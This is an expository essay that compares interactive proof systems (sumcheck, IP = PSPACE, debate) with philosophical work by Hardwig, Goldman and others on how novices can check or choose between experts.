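# Interactive proof systems as a model of novices checking experts

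## The layperson's problem and the basic terms of interactive proofs

An interactive proof system is a procedure by which a weak but careful questioner checks the claims of a far more powerful party that may be lying. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s and have since proved how much such a questioner can check. The questioner's problem is much older, and in Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

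In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only a doctor can test whether someone else is a doctor. Critias has defined temperance as a "science of science", a general knowledge of what knowledge is, and Socrates asks how this would help someone examine a doctor. A man knows health through medicine and building through the builder's art, so someone who had only the general science could tell at most that the doctor knows something, but not what. To test him as a doctor, the examiner would have to take up cases of health and disease and judge whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in them, which requires knowing medicine.

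The philosopher John Hardwig reached a similar conclusion about modern laypeople. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he allowed that a layman may catch the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions. But to confirm a suspicion about his own doctor, the layman would generally have to know what doctors know, and if he raises an objection, only the expert can judge whether it is a good one. In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this reliance on experts blind.

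Hardwig argued in the earlier paper that deferring to the expert is usually rational, so in calling this deference blind he did not mean that it is foolish. How blind it has to be is a separate question. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, noticed that Hardwig first wrote "at least partially blind" and then dropped the qualifier. Goldman's own novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. The usual reply to Hardwig, as Miller and Freiman report in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, is that a hearer normally has indirect evidence, such as several people's confirmation of the same report or an expert's record of correct predictions.

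Indirect evidence of this sort concerns the expert's honesty, competence and past. In an interactive proof, the questioner assumes nothing about the other party's character and draws all his evidence from the exchange itself. He does not become an expert in the process, either. Goldman stipulates that time, cost or lack of ability keeps the novice from becoming an expert before he has to decide, and the mathematical theory builds in a comparable limit.

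### Prover and verifier

The prover stands for the expert and has unlimited computing power. It makes a claim, answers questions about it, and may lie whenever lying helps. The verifier, who stands for the novice, can carry out only short computations but may toss coins whose results the prover cannot predict. The two exchange messages in turn, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

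Suppose a wine taster claims that two wines differ, but the man drinking with her can't taste any difference. He lets her try both bottles. Then, out of her sight, he tosses a coin, pours from the left bottle on heads and from the right on tails, and asks her which bottle the glass came from. He does this twenty times and believes her only if she is right every time.

If the wines differ and she can always taste the difference, she passes. This property is called *completeness*, which means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. If the two bottles hold the same wine, tasting the glass tells her nothing about how the coin landed. She can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This property is called *soundness*, meaning that no prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability.

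Real tasters slip, of course. One who is right nine times in ten would get through all twenty glasses only about once in eight attempts. The drinker can settle for fifteen right answers out of twenty, and then this taster passes about 99 times in a hundred, while a guesser passes about twice. For this reason the general definition asks for a gap between two probabilities and not for certainty:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover with probability at least 2/3.
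- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The exact fractions don't matter, because the verifier can make both kinds of error as unlikely as he likes by repeating the whole procedure and taking the majority result.

Soundness covers every possible prover, but completeness covers only an honest prover with the ability to prove the claim. So if the taster fails, the drinker cannot conclude that the wines are the same, because the taster may just be bad at telling them apart.

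Socrates assumed that an examiner must judge whether the doctor's statements about health and disease are true, but the drinker doesn't judge any statement about taste. He asks a question whose answer he already knows, because he did the pouring, and which she can answer only if her claim is true. His test is an exception to Socrates's argument, though perhaps a narrow one, since it is hard to see how a patient could use a coin toss to test a diagnosis. How widely the method applies depends on the kind of question. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much time and memory a computation needs, provides a way to classify questions.

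### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of its steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the question, such as n² or n³ for a question n symbols long. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, too many for a computer to finish in any reasonable time. Theorists use polynomial time as their model of what is feasible, and P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle in polynomial time. In an interactive proof, this limit applies to the verifier but not to the prover.

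Suppose someone wants to know whether a map with fifty regions can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are 3⁵⁰ ways to colour it, roughly 7 × 10²³, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need some 23 million years to try them all. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time on every map. Checking a finished colouring is easy, however, because a flat map of fifty regions has at most 144 pairs of neighbours, and the checker looks at each pair once.

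*NP* is the class of questions like this one, whose "yes" answers have a written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Such a proof is the simplest possible interactive proof, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier reads it. Some "no" answers also have short proofs. For example, Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so three colours are not enough for a map of Europe. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every map that cannot be coloured with three colours.

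The other question is whether the first player has a forced win in a game where two players alternate for n moves and anyone can quickly tell from the finished game who won. A forced win means that she has an opening move such that, whatever the reply, she has a next move such that, whatever the reply to that, and so on to the end, she wins. The obvious way to prove that she has one is to write out a complete strategy. But if n is 100 and each player has two options at every turn, her opponent moves fifty times, so the strategy must cover 2⁵⁰ different courses of play, about a quadrillion. No known kind of short written proof works for all such games.

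The forced-win question can be answered with little memory, though the computation may take longer than the age of the universe. A computer can play through the possible games one at a time, noting at each of the 100 moves only which option it is trying and whether the other has already turned out to win. When it finishes a line of play, it erases those notes and reuses the space. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the forced-win question is among the hardest in it.

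Interaction makes up for the lack of a written proof. A verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking one prover random questions (the theorem IP = PSPACE). A judge who only listens can check the same answers when two provers argue against each other (DEBATE = PSPACE).

### What theorists have proved about these classes, and what is open

Every question in P is also in NP, since a verifier who can find the answer alone needs no proof. Every question in NP is also in PSPACE, since a computer can write down each possible proof in turn, check it and erase it. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, that NP differs from PSPACE, or even that P differs from PSPACE.

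AI systems settled several old problems in this field in the autumn of 2026, so any statement that a problem is open needs a date. At the end of November, P versus NP had been open for 55 years, and most computer scientists still expected the two classes to differ (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026). The closest result came on 23 November, when OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue in which polynomials replace yes-or-no questions and a computation may only add and multiply. The next day, Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP remain unseparated because computations restricted in this way could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof brings no technique for handling ordinary ones.

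Experts disagree about how long that will last. Fortnow called P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". One day later Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He also mentioned a new theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with only two messages, if the prover and verifier may exchange quantum messages.

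That autumn, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the satisfiability problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The conjecture is false, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains. This does not put satisfiability in P, because a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still outgrow every polynomial. It also does not help anyone solve an actual formula. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) works out from the paper's own parameters that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer. Classes such as P describe what happens as questions grow without limit, so they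 are a rougher guide to a question of a given size.

The theorems about provers and verifiers hold however the open problems are resolved, but they would be less interesting if P equaled PSPACE. The verifier could then, in principle, answer every question discussed so far in polynomial time without the prover. The gap between novice and expert in this model therefore depends on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ, which nearly everyone believes but has not been proved.

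### Oracles and human judgement

An *oracle* is a black box that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step. To find out what a proof relies on, theorists give every party access to the same oracle and see whether the theorem still holds. If it holds for every oracle, the theorem *relativises*.

With an oracle, a box that immediately answers every forced-win question, finding a solution becomes as easy as checking one, so P and NP are equal. A different oracle accepts only certain secret passwords, and the problem is to decide whether it accepts any password of length n. Someone who knows one can prove it with a single query, while someone who does not may have to try them all, so P and NP differ with this oracle. As Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, an argument that works equally well with every oracle therefore cannot settle P versus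 NP. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, counts this among three proven barriers that rule out whole families of proof techniques.

Human judgement looks much like an oracle. A person can say which of two summaries is fairer to the original, often at once, but nobody can write down the rule she follows as a formula. A protocol that needs the formula therefore can't use her as the judge. So a theorem about verifiers carries over to human judgement most safely if it relativises. The theorem DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, unlike IP = PSPACE.

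Comparing people to an oracle overstates their reliability. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer counts as correct by definition, but people get tired, change their minds and make mistakes.

### Optimal play

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two have nothing to gain by making a deal. For example, suppose two players start with seven counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If a player faces three counters, her opponent can force a win, because she must leave one or two and her opponent can take them. The same is true if she faces six, because her opponent can leave her three on the next turn. So the first player can win by taking one counter, which leaves six, and then taking two whenever her opponent takes one, and one whenever her opponent takes two.

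*Optimal play* means that each side makes a winning move whenever one exists. In a finite two-player game with no chance, hidden moves or draws, one player can always force a win. If both play optimally, that player wins, and the result depends only on the starting position.

A novice who knows nothing about multiples of three can still see who takes the last counter. If he is sure that both players are perfect, he learns from the result which of them had the winning position at the start. If they are ordinary players, he may learn only which of them is better at the game. A *debate*, in the technical sense, is a game of this type in which two provers take turns defending opposite answers and a polynomial-time judge names the winner. The designer must set the rules so that the prover with the true answer holds the winning position.

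Perfect play is easy to learn in a game with seven counters, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the winning move in a general game of a hundred moves. The definition of optimal play assumes that the players can find it anyway.

Applying these theorems to human experts and novices requires assuming that the honest expert always finds the best reply, however hard it is to find, that the judge never errs when he has to check a single step himself, and that the disputed question has a definite true answer.

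## Goldman on choosing between two experts who disagree

Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her wall and calls in two surveyors. Adams says the house is sinking and needs new foundations. Brown says the clay under it shrinks every dry summer and she only needs to fill the crack. The homeowner knows nothing about soil and cannot learn enough before she has to decide. Goldman calls her situation the *novice/2-expert problem* and asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert more than the other.

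The homeowner needs evidence about Adams and Brown themselves. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, but that principle doesn't help her choose, because it would entitle her to believe both surveyors, and they contradict each other.

Another surveyor could assess the two experts by comparing their past opinions with his own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. He could also ask colleagues whose judgement he has tested in the same way. Both methods rely on his own opinions about subsidence, and the homeowner has none that she trusts. She is more like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he may be able to find out whether each witness was there and how good her eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people who claim superior knowledge.

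Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about her field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also have a substantial number of true beliefs, since avoiding one or two popular errors does not make anyone an expert, and she must be able to use them to answer new questions. Reputation plays no part in the definition. Someone who knows all the evidence and arguments in a field but is largely wrong about its main questions is an expert only in a weak sense.

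Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, objects that having true beliefs is not enough to make someone an expert. He imagines Max, who cannot do any advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician as a friend, who instantly answers whatever he asks. Max can form true beliefs on almost any mathematical question, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they have and their skill in reasoning from it. The difference hardly matters to a novice who only wants the right answer, because Max's answers are as good as his friend's. It matters more if she tries to judge people by how they argue, since Max cannot defend an answer he knows only from his friend.

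### Esoteric and exoteric statements

An *esoteric* statement belongs to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot find out for herself whether it is true. An *exoteric* statement is one she can check, either now or later. If Adams says that the crack is four millimetres wide, the homeowner can check with a ruler. If he says that clay of this type could not move a wall so far, she understands him but cannot tell whether he is right. Goldman presumes that much of any expert's argument is esoteric. Even when the novice accepts the evidence, she is badly placed to judge how strongly it supports the conclusion.

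The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can see for themselves. Novices can therefore test an astronomer without learning astronomy, by recording her predictions and waiting. If her predictions keep coming true, they can infer that she has some way of knowing that they lack, even if they never find out what it is.

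Similarly, a driver who can't fix his car can tell afterwards whether the mechanic's repair worked. An expert's success is unlikely to be luck when she had to pick one answer from a great many, as a doctor does when choosing among tens of thousands of medicines. The wine drinker with his two bottles used a similar check, except that he already knew the right answer when he asked.

### Five sources of evidence

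Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other putative experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", people who can judge who is an expert, including the degrees and other credentials they award
- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' past track records

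Interests are often the easiest to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 per cent of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to notice, because the other experts she might ask have it too.

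Goldman says that a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who shows no sign of bias over one who is clearly biased. He gives no rule for cases where the sources of evidence conflict, for instance if Adams argues better but also earns money from laying foundations. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out this gap in *Non experts*. They also object that he assumes the novice is competent and unbiased, whereas real people more readily accept messages that suit what they already believe. A homeowner who has always thought her house sound may find Brown convincing for that reason alone.

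### Judging experts by how they argue

An argument can give a novice two kinds of reason to accept its conclusion. In *direct argumentative justification*, she gains good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. This is what usually happens when one person persuades another, but it seldom works between expert and novice, because many of the premises are esoteric and the rival expert disputes them.

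In *indirect argumentative justification*, the homeowner judges the two surveyors by how they perform in the debate. Suppose that Adams offers an apparent rebuttal whenever Brown presents evidence, but Brown never answers Adams's evidence. The homeowner can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but she can see that only Adams offers them. Goldman calls this *dialectical superiority*. She may infer that Adams knows more, since that would explain why he always has an answer, and that he is therefore more likely to be right. Hardwig had emphasized that a novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

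Goldman treats dialectical superiority as an indicator that can mislead, and he trusts style even less. A quick, smooth reply may mean that the expert has already thought the point through, or only that he has been well coached. Goldman cites Scott Brewer, who argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1998 that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. In such a market, people can buy a confident manner whether or not they are right. The sophists sold it in ancient Greece, and expert witnesses trade in it in legal systems where each side hires its own.

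Goldman can accept all of this and tell the novice to ignore the experts' manner and look only at which points go unanswered. But people can learn to produce apparent rebuttals too. Grundmann argues that a quack might do at least as well on this measure as a competent expert. If the novice counts only *good* rebuttals, she needs to be an expert to recognise them. Neil Levy goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

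Goldman's test can therefore catch an impostor who knows too little to keep answering, but probably not one who has prepared. A better test would need rules that make it hard to keep defending a falsehood, and computer scientists who study debate as a game look for such rules.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose the homeowner calls in a third surveyor, Clark, and he agrees with Adams. Goldman shows that this need not make her more confident that the house is sinking. He uses Bayes's rule, a formula for how far a person should change her confidence when she gets new evidence.

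Let H be the claim that the house is sinking, and suppose that at the start the homeowner thinks H as likely as not. Suppose also that Adams reports subsidence in 80 per cent of houses that have it and in 20 per cent of houses that don't. His report is then four times as likely if H is true as if H is false:

P(Adams says H | H) / P(Adams says H | not H) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

The vertical bar means "given that". Bayes's rule tells her to multiply her odds by this ratio, so they go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, and her confidence rises to 80 per cent. When Clark agrees, she multiplies the odds again, by this ratio:

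P(Clark says H | Adams says H, and H) / P(Clark says H | Adams says H, and not H)

So she has to ask how much more likely Clark is to agree with Adams when Adams is right than when he is wrong. The answer depends on how Clark forms his opinions:

| How Clark forms his opinion | Agrees if Adams is right | Agrees if Adams is wrong | Ratio | Homeowner's confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats what Adams says | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
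| Repeats it in 40% of cases, whether or not it is true | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Reads Adams's report and looks for mistakes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Inspects the house separately and is as accurate as Adams | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

If Clark always repeats what Adams says, his agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a hundred others who did the same. Goldman compares such people to the slavish followers of a guru. In the second row of the table, Clark disagrees with Adams more often than not, but his agreement still adds no evidence, because he is no more likely to agree when Adams is right than when Adams is wrong. Goldman calls anyone like this a *non-discriminating reflector*. Clark's agreement adds evidence if he is more likely to agree with a true report than with a false one, even if he is not wholly independent of Adams.

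This is why following the majority of experts can be a mistake. Suppose that four surveyors say the house is sinking, but three of them are merely repeating the fourth, Adams, while two others inspect it separately and say that it isn't. If all six were independent and equally accurate, and each report changed the odds by a factor of 4, the odds would be 16 to 1 that it is sinking. But the three followers add no evidence, so only Adams's report counts against the two opposing ones, and the odds are 4 to 1 that it isn't sinking. Goldman's own example is creationism. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

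The calculation requires the novice to know something about how the experts reached their views. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, the novice could presume that the experts' opinions are independent of each other. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He thinks the novice needs some reason to believe that Clark either made his own observations or considered objections that Adams had overlooked. She may have such a reason if the experts are scientists and she knows that scientists habitually criticise each other's work.

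David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and he offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. According to Alves and Posselt's reconstruction in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the assumption is that the probabilities stay fixed. But these probabilities represent what it is rational for the novice to believe, and she may change her mind about an expert when she learns who follows him. If sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record trust his forecast for tomorrow, that is some evidence that he is good, because people who are bad at forecasting can still be good judges of forecasters.

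For example, suppose half the surveyors in town are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half only guess. The homeowner doesn't know which kind Adams is, so his report that the house is sinking makes her 70 per cent confident that it is. A local builder can't judge cracks himself, but he has worked with surveyors for years, and he trusts 80 per cent of the good ones and only 20 per cent of the guessers. If he trusts Adams, the chance that Adams is a good surveyor rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the homeowner's confidence that the house is sinking rises to 82 per cent.

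The builder's agreement counts even though he never looked at the crack. But he also meets the condition in Goldman's calculation, since he agrees with about 59 per cent of correct reports of subsidence and only 30 per cent of incorrect ones. This is because a larger share of the correct reports come from good surveyors. Coady's objection therefore does not refute Goldman's calculation. Goldman was wrong only in supposing that a second person must have thought about the disputed question himself for his agreement to count.

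Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, defends Goldman further by separating the builder's good opinion of Adams from his agreement about the crack. Barnett gives the example of a student who checks that a classmate is reliable and then copies her exam answers. His favourable judgement of her is evidence, and it would be just as good if he fell ill and missed the exam. Anyone who already knows about that judgement can predict that his answers will match hers, so his answers add nothing. In general, Barnett says, a second opinion adds nothing to the first if the novice could have predicted it with certainty from the first.

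On this view, experts can be dependent without having met. Barnett imagines two methods of telling the sex of a chicken, each right 90 per cent of the time and impossible to misapply. One person uses the first method and says that a chicken is female, while millions of people use the second and say that it is male. An onlooker should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female, because the millions were bound to agree. The homeowner would therefore have to ask both whether Clark and Adams had talked and whether they had used the same test.

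### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, though she will often have no access to them. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Grundmann adds that mathematics, history and philosophy make few predictions that the public could see come true, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where outsiders cannot judge the results. Goldman suggests that once novices have verified the few experts whose records they can check, they can also trust the people whom those experts train or recommend.

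Alice Huang shows in *Track Records* that judging experts by their records can go wrong even if every record is complete, accurate and public. In her computer simulation, a group of scientists estimates how often a biased coin lands heads. At each of 100 steps, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her estimate, and some make larger errors than others when revising. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists rank each other by these records but form their estimates alone. In the other, they also move their estimates towards those of the colleagues with the best records.

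Learning from the best forecasters made the group's estimates less accurate on average over 600 runs. It also greatly weakened the link between being accurate and being consulted. Huang's explanation is that early records are short, so some scientists come top by luck, and their errors spread as others move towards them. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, everyone's estimates are so similar that it is hard to tell the scientists apart by their records.

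When Huang made the scientists wait until the 51st step before consulting anyone, accuracy improved greatly. Making half of them choose their informants at random helped only a little. She compares her results with a model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult and the outcome is much better. The danger seems to depend on how quickly reputations form.

Goldman could reply that his novice is not part of the group, and that when Huang's scientists worked alone, their records showed which of them were accurate. So an expert's long record of independent predictions is still good evidence. Huang's result is a stronger objection to Goldman's further step, in which the novice also trusts the experts recommended by those she has checked. If the homeowner asks surveyors which of their colleagues they respect most, they may name someone who was lucky early in his career.

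### Whether the novice already needs expertise

Levy agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out reliable experts and that people often gain knowledge by using them. But he denies that the criteria can answer Hardwig. To do that, they would have to let a novice check whether she trusts the right people, and Levy argues that this checking takes expertise she lacks.

To decide how much weight to give the agreement of other experts, a novice must judge whether those experts depend on each other too much. Scientists cannot avoid some dependence. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without being a specialist in it, and she may ignore a whole line of research because her colleagues have given it up. How much dependence is healthy varies by field, and only someone who knows the field can judge. People who deny climate change often attribute the scientific consensus to groupthink, so a novice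 who is unsure about climate change has to decide whether climate scientists depend on each other too much.

Levy finds similar problems with the other criteria. Climate sceptics funded by industry accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and a novice would need to know a good deal about research funding to see why the two cases differ. Dissenters can also have excellent credentials, as Frederick Seitz did. He was a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Even a mechanic's record is less informative than it looks, because a driver can tell that his new brake pads work but not whether he needed them.

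Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert judges a question in someone else's field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides between two experts does much the same with even less knowledge. In his view, people use Goldman's criteria to extend the trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts the established universities will trust a person with a degree from one. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can apply the criteria just as carefully and end up further from the truth.

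Goldman's best available reply is the eclipse, because a person in Santa Fe can see the sun go dark without trusting any institution. Levy allows that some records are this plain, but he says that disputes with such records tend not to last, because people have already used the records to settle them. If so, novices have sometimes identified the better expert without becoming experts, so their trust need not always be as blind as Hardwig said. Goldman claimed little more than that and called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

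Levy's objection is much stronger for disputes that persist, where both sides have credentials, allies and fluent replies. If the homeowner can wait, she may still be able to judge between Adams and Brown by asking each to write down how the crack will change over the next twelve months, and then measuring it. If she has to decide this week, and neither surveyor has a record she can check, she will probably have to rely on people she already trusts.

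## One expert questioned at random: the theorem IP = PSPACE

A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him. His friend tells him that one is red and the other green. To test her, he shows her a ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and tosses a coin. He swaps the balls only if it lands heads. Then he brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them.

This test works like the wine drinker's. If the colours differ, his friend can tell every time. If the balls are the same colour, she is lying and has to guess, so she passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ.

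In *IP = PSPACE*, Adi Shamir (1992) proved that asking a single prover random questions works for every problem in PSPACE, including the forced-win question. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier.

### Why the questions must be unpredictable

Suppose the man swaps the balls in every odd-numbered round and his friend notices the pattern. She can then answer correctly without looking, so her answers are no longer evidence about the balls. An audit announced in advance has the same weakness.

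A verifier who tosses no coins gains nothing from a conversation, because each of his questions follows by a fixed rule from the claim and the answers so far. The prover can apply the rule herself and write down the whole conversation in advance. The verifier then reads it and checks that he would have asked those questions and accepted at the end. As Thaler (2023) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, this reduces the interactive proof to an ordinary written one, so a verifier without coins can check only problems in NP.

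Such a verifier also cannot settle for a small chance of error. If any conversation would convince him of a given false claim, a prover with unlimited computing power will find it, so his chance of being fooled by that claim is either zero or one.

Tossing coins without a conversation doesn't seem to help much. If the prover sends a single message and the verifier tosses coins only while checking it, most theorists believe he can again check no more than NP. The extra power comes from combining coin tosses with conversation, because the prover then has to commit to each answer before she learns the next question.

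The verifier doesn't always need to keep his coin tosses secret. The colour-blind man must hide his toss until his friend has answered, but in other protocols the verifier draws a random number and sends it to the prover as his question. Thaler reports a theorem by Goldwasser and Sipser that any protocol with hidden coins can be converted into one where the prover sees every toss immediately. The prover also sees every toss immediately in the protocol behind Shamir's theorem.

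### The sumcheck protocol

In the *sumcheck protocol*, the prover claims to know the value of a sum that the verifier has no time to add up. Thaler illustrates it with the polynomial

g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc

and the sum of its values over all eight ways of setting a, b and c to 0 or 1. The term 2a³ contributes 2 in the four cases where a is 1, and ac and bc each contribute 1 in two cases, so the sum is 8 + 2 + 2 = 12. Anyone can check this by hand. But with a hundred variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, and the protocol would work in the same way.

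Both parties calculate in the *field of 101 elements*. They use only the numbers from 0 to 100 and replace every result by its remainder on division by 101, so 60 + 50 is 9. Because 101 is prime, division also works, and two different polynomials of degree at most d still take the same value at no more than d points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once. The field has to be larger than any value the sum could take, since otherwise the parties could not tell 12 from 113.

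An honest prover claims 12. She then adds up g over b and c only, leaving a as a variable:

2a³ + (2a³ + a) + 2a³ + (2a³ + a + 1) = 8a³ + 2a + 1

She sends this polynomial to the verifier. He puts in a = 0 and a = 1, gets 1 and 11, and sees that they add up to 12. So the polynomial fits the claim, but he doesn't yet know whether it is the right polynomial. To test it, he draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 2, puts that in for a, and gets 69. If the polynomial is right, g(2, b, c) must add up to 69 over the four settings of b and c. This is the same kind of claim as the original, with one variable fewer, and they deal with it in the same way.

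Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. If she sends the true polynomial, the two values add up to 12 and the verifier rejects at once. So she has to send a false one, such as 8a³ + 3a + 1. The table shows both provers' runs when the verifier draws 2, 3 and 6.

| Step | Honest prover | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 12 | 13 |
| Polynomial in a | 8a³ + 2a + 1 | 8a³ + 3a + 1 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
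| Its value at a = 2, the new claim | 69 | 71 |
| Polynomial in b | 34 + b | 34 + 3b |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 34 + 37 = 71 |
| Its value at b = 3, the new claim | 37 | 43 |
| Polynomial in c | 16 + 5c | 16 + 11c |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 27 = 43 |
| Its value at c = 6 | 46 | 82 |
| g(2, 3, 6), which the verifier works out himself | 46, accepts | 46, rejects |

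A lying prover can pass every check except the last. Each false claim forces her to make another about a smaller sum, until the claim is about a single value of g, which the verifier can calculate without her.

She escapes detection if the verifier draws a number at which her false polynomial agrees with the true one, because her next claim is then true and she can answer honestly for the rest of the conversation. Her polynomial, 8a³ + 3a + 1, agrees with the true one only at a = 0. A cleverer liar would send 59a³ + 48a² + 5a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 also add up to 13, but which agrees with the true polynomial at 0, 2 and 3. The verifier drew 2, so she would have escaped detection if she had sent that polynomial.

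She can't do better than three such numbers in this round. The verifier rejects any polynomial of higher degree than g has in the variable concerned, and g has degree 3 in a. In b and c it has degree 1, so at most one number can save her in each of those rounds. Her chance of getting away with the claim is therefore at most

3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101

or just under 5 per cent. Thaler's general bound multiplies the number of variables by the highest degree, which gives 9/101 here. It is looser because it treats b and c as if they too had degree 3.

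The verifier can reduce the error further by using a larger field. Practical systems use fields of between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ elements, in which a lying prover's chance of success is negligible. If g has a hundred variables and low degree in each, the verifier reads a hundred short polynomials and computes one value of g, while the prover needs roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Until the last step, the verifier only needs to know how high g's degree can be in each variable.

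### From sums to forced wins

Before 1989, theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could check little more than written ones. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists did not expect interactive proofs for claims like "this map cannot be coloured with three colours". The chronology in *Lecture Notes 22* dates the protocol that proved the theorists wrong to 13 December 1989 and Shamir's theorem to 26 December.

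Lund and colleagues worked with the *permanent* of a table of zeros and ones. If the table records which of N boys and N girls are willing to dance together, its permanent is the number of ways to pair everyone off. Their verifier breaks a claim about a large table into claims about smaller ones. He then merges the claims two at a time by asking for the permanent at a random point on the line through both tables. If either claim was false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too.

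A protocol for counting can also check "no" answers. For example, to check that a map cannot be coloured with three colours, the verifier checks that the number of valid three-colourings is zero. Babai, Fortnow and Shamir found a more direct way to count, which starts by turning a logical formula into a polynomial. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, so "not x" becomes 1 − x and "x and y" becomes xy. If the polynomial is 1 for every setting that makes the formula true and 0 for every other setting, its sum over all settings is the number of solutions, which the verifier can check using sumcheck.

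Shamir extended this to forced wins. Take a tiny game in which two players each choose 0 or 1, and Ann wins if the choices differ. If x is her opponent's choice and y is hers, the polynomial

P(x, y) = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y

is 1 when she wins and 0 when she loses. Suppose her opponent chooses first. Ann has a forced win if for every x there is some y that wins. Shamir's method adds over her options, since one good reply is enough, and multiplies over her opponent's, since she needs a reply to each:

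(P(0,0) + P(0,1)) × (P(1,0) + P(1,1)) = (0 + 1) × (1 + 0) = 1

The result is not zero, so she has a forced win. If Ann has to choose first, the order of adding and multiplying changes:

P(0,0) × P(1,0) + P(0,1) × P(1,1) = 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0

Now she has no forced win, because her opponent can copy her. A game of a hundred moves gives fifty additions for her moves, alternating with fifty multiplications for her opponent's. The verifier removes these operations one at a time, as in sumcheck, except that for the opponent's moves he checks that the product of the two values, instead of their sum, equals the claimed number.

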